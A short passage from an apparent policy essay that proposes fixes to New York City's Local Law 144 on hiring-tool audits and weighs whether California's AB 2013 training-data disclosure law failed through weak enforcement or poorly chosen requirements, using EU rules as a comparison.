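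Local Law 144 would be fairly easy to repair. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place, in a standard format, and keep the old ones. Researchers could then compare tools and follow them over time. Employers that think their tools are exempt would also need to explain why. But rejected applicants would still need a way to act on the information, which probably means either a limit on acceptable ratios or a process for challenging a rejection.

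AB 2013 is harder to repair, but the EU's rules offer a rough test of what went wrong. Many of the same developers have to summarise their training data for both jurisdictions. The EU has a standard template, a single authority and the threat of large fines, none of which California has. If the European summaries become more specific and developers start to use data differently, California's main problem was probably weak enforcement. If the summaries stay just as vague, lawmakers asked for the wrong information.
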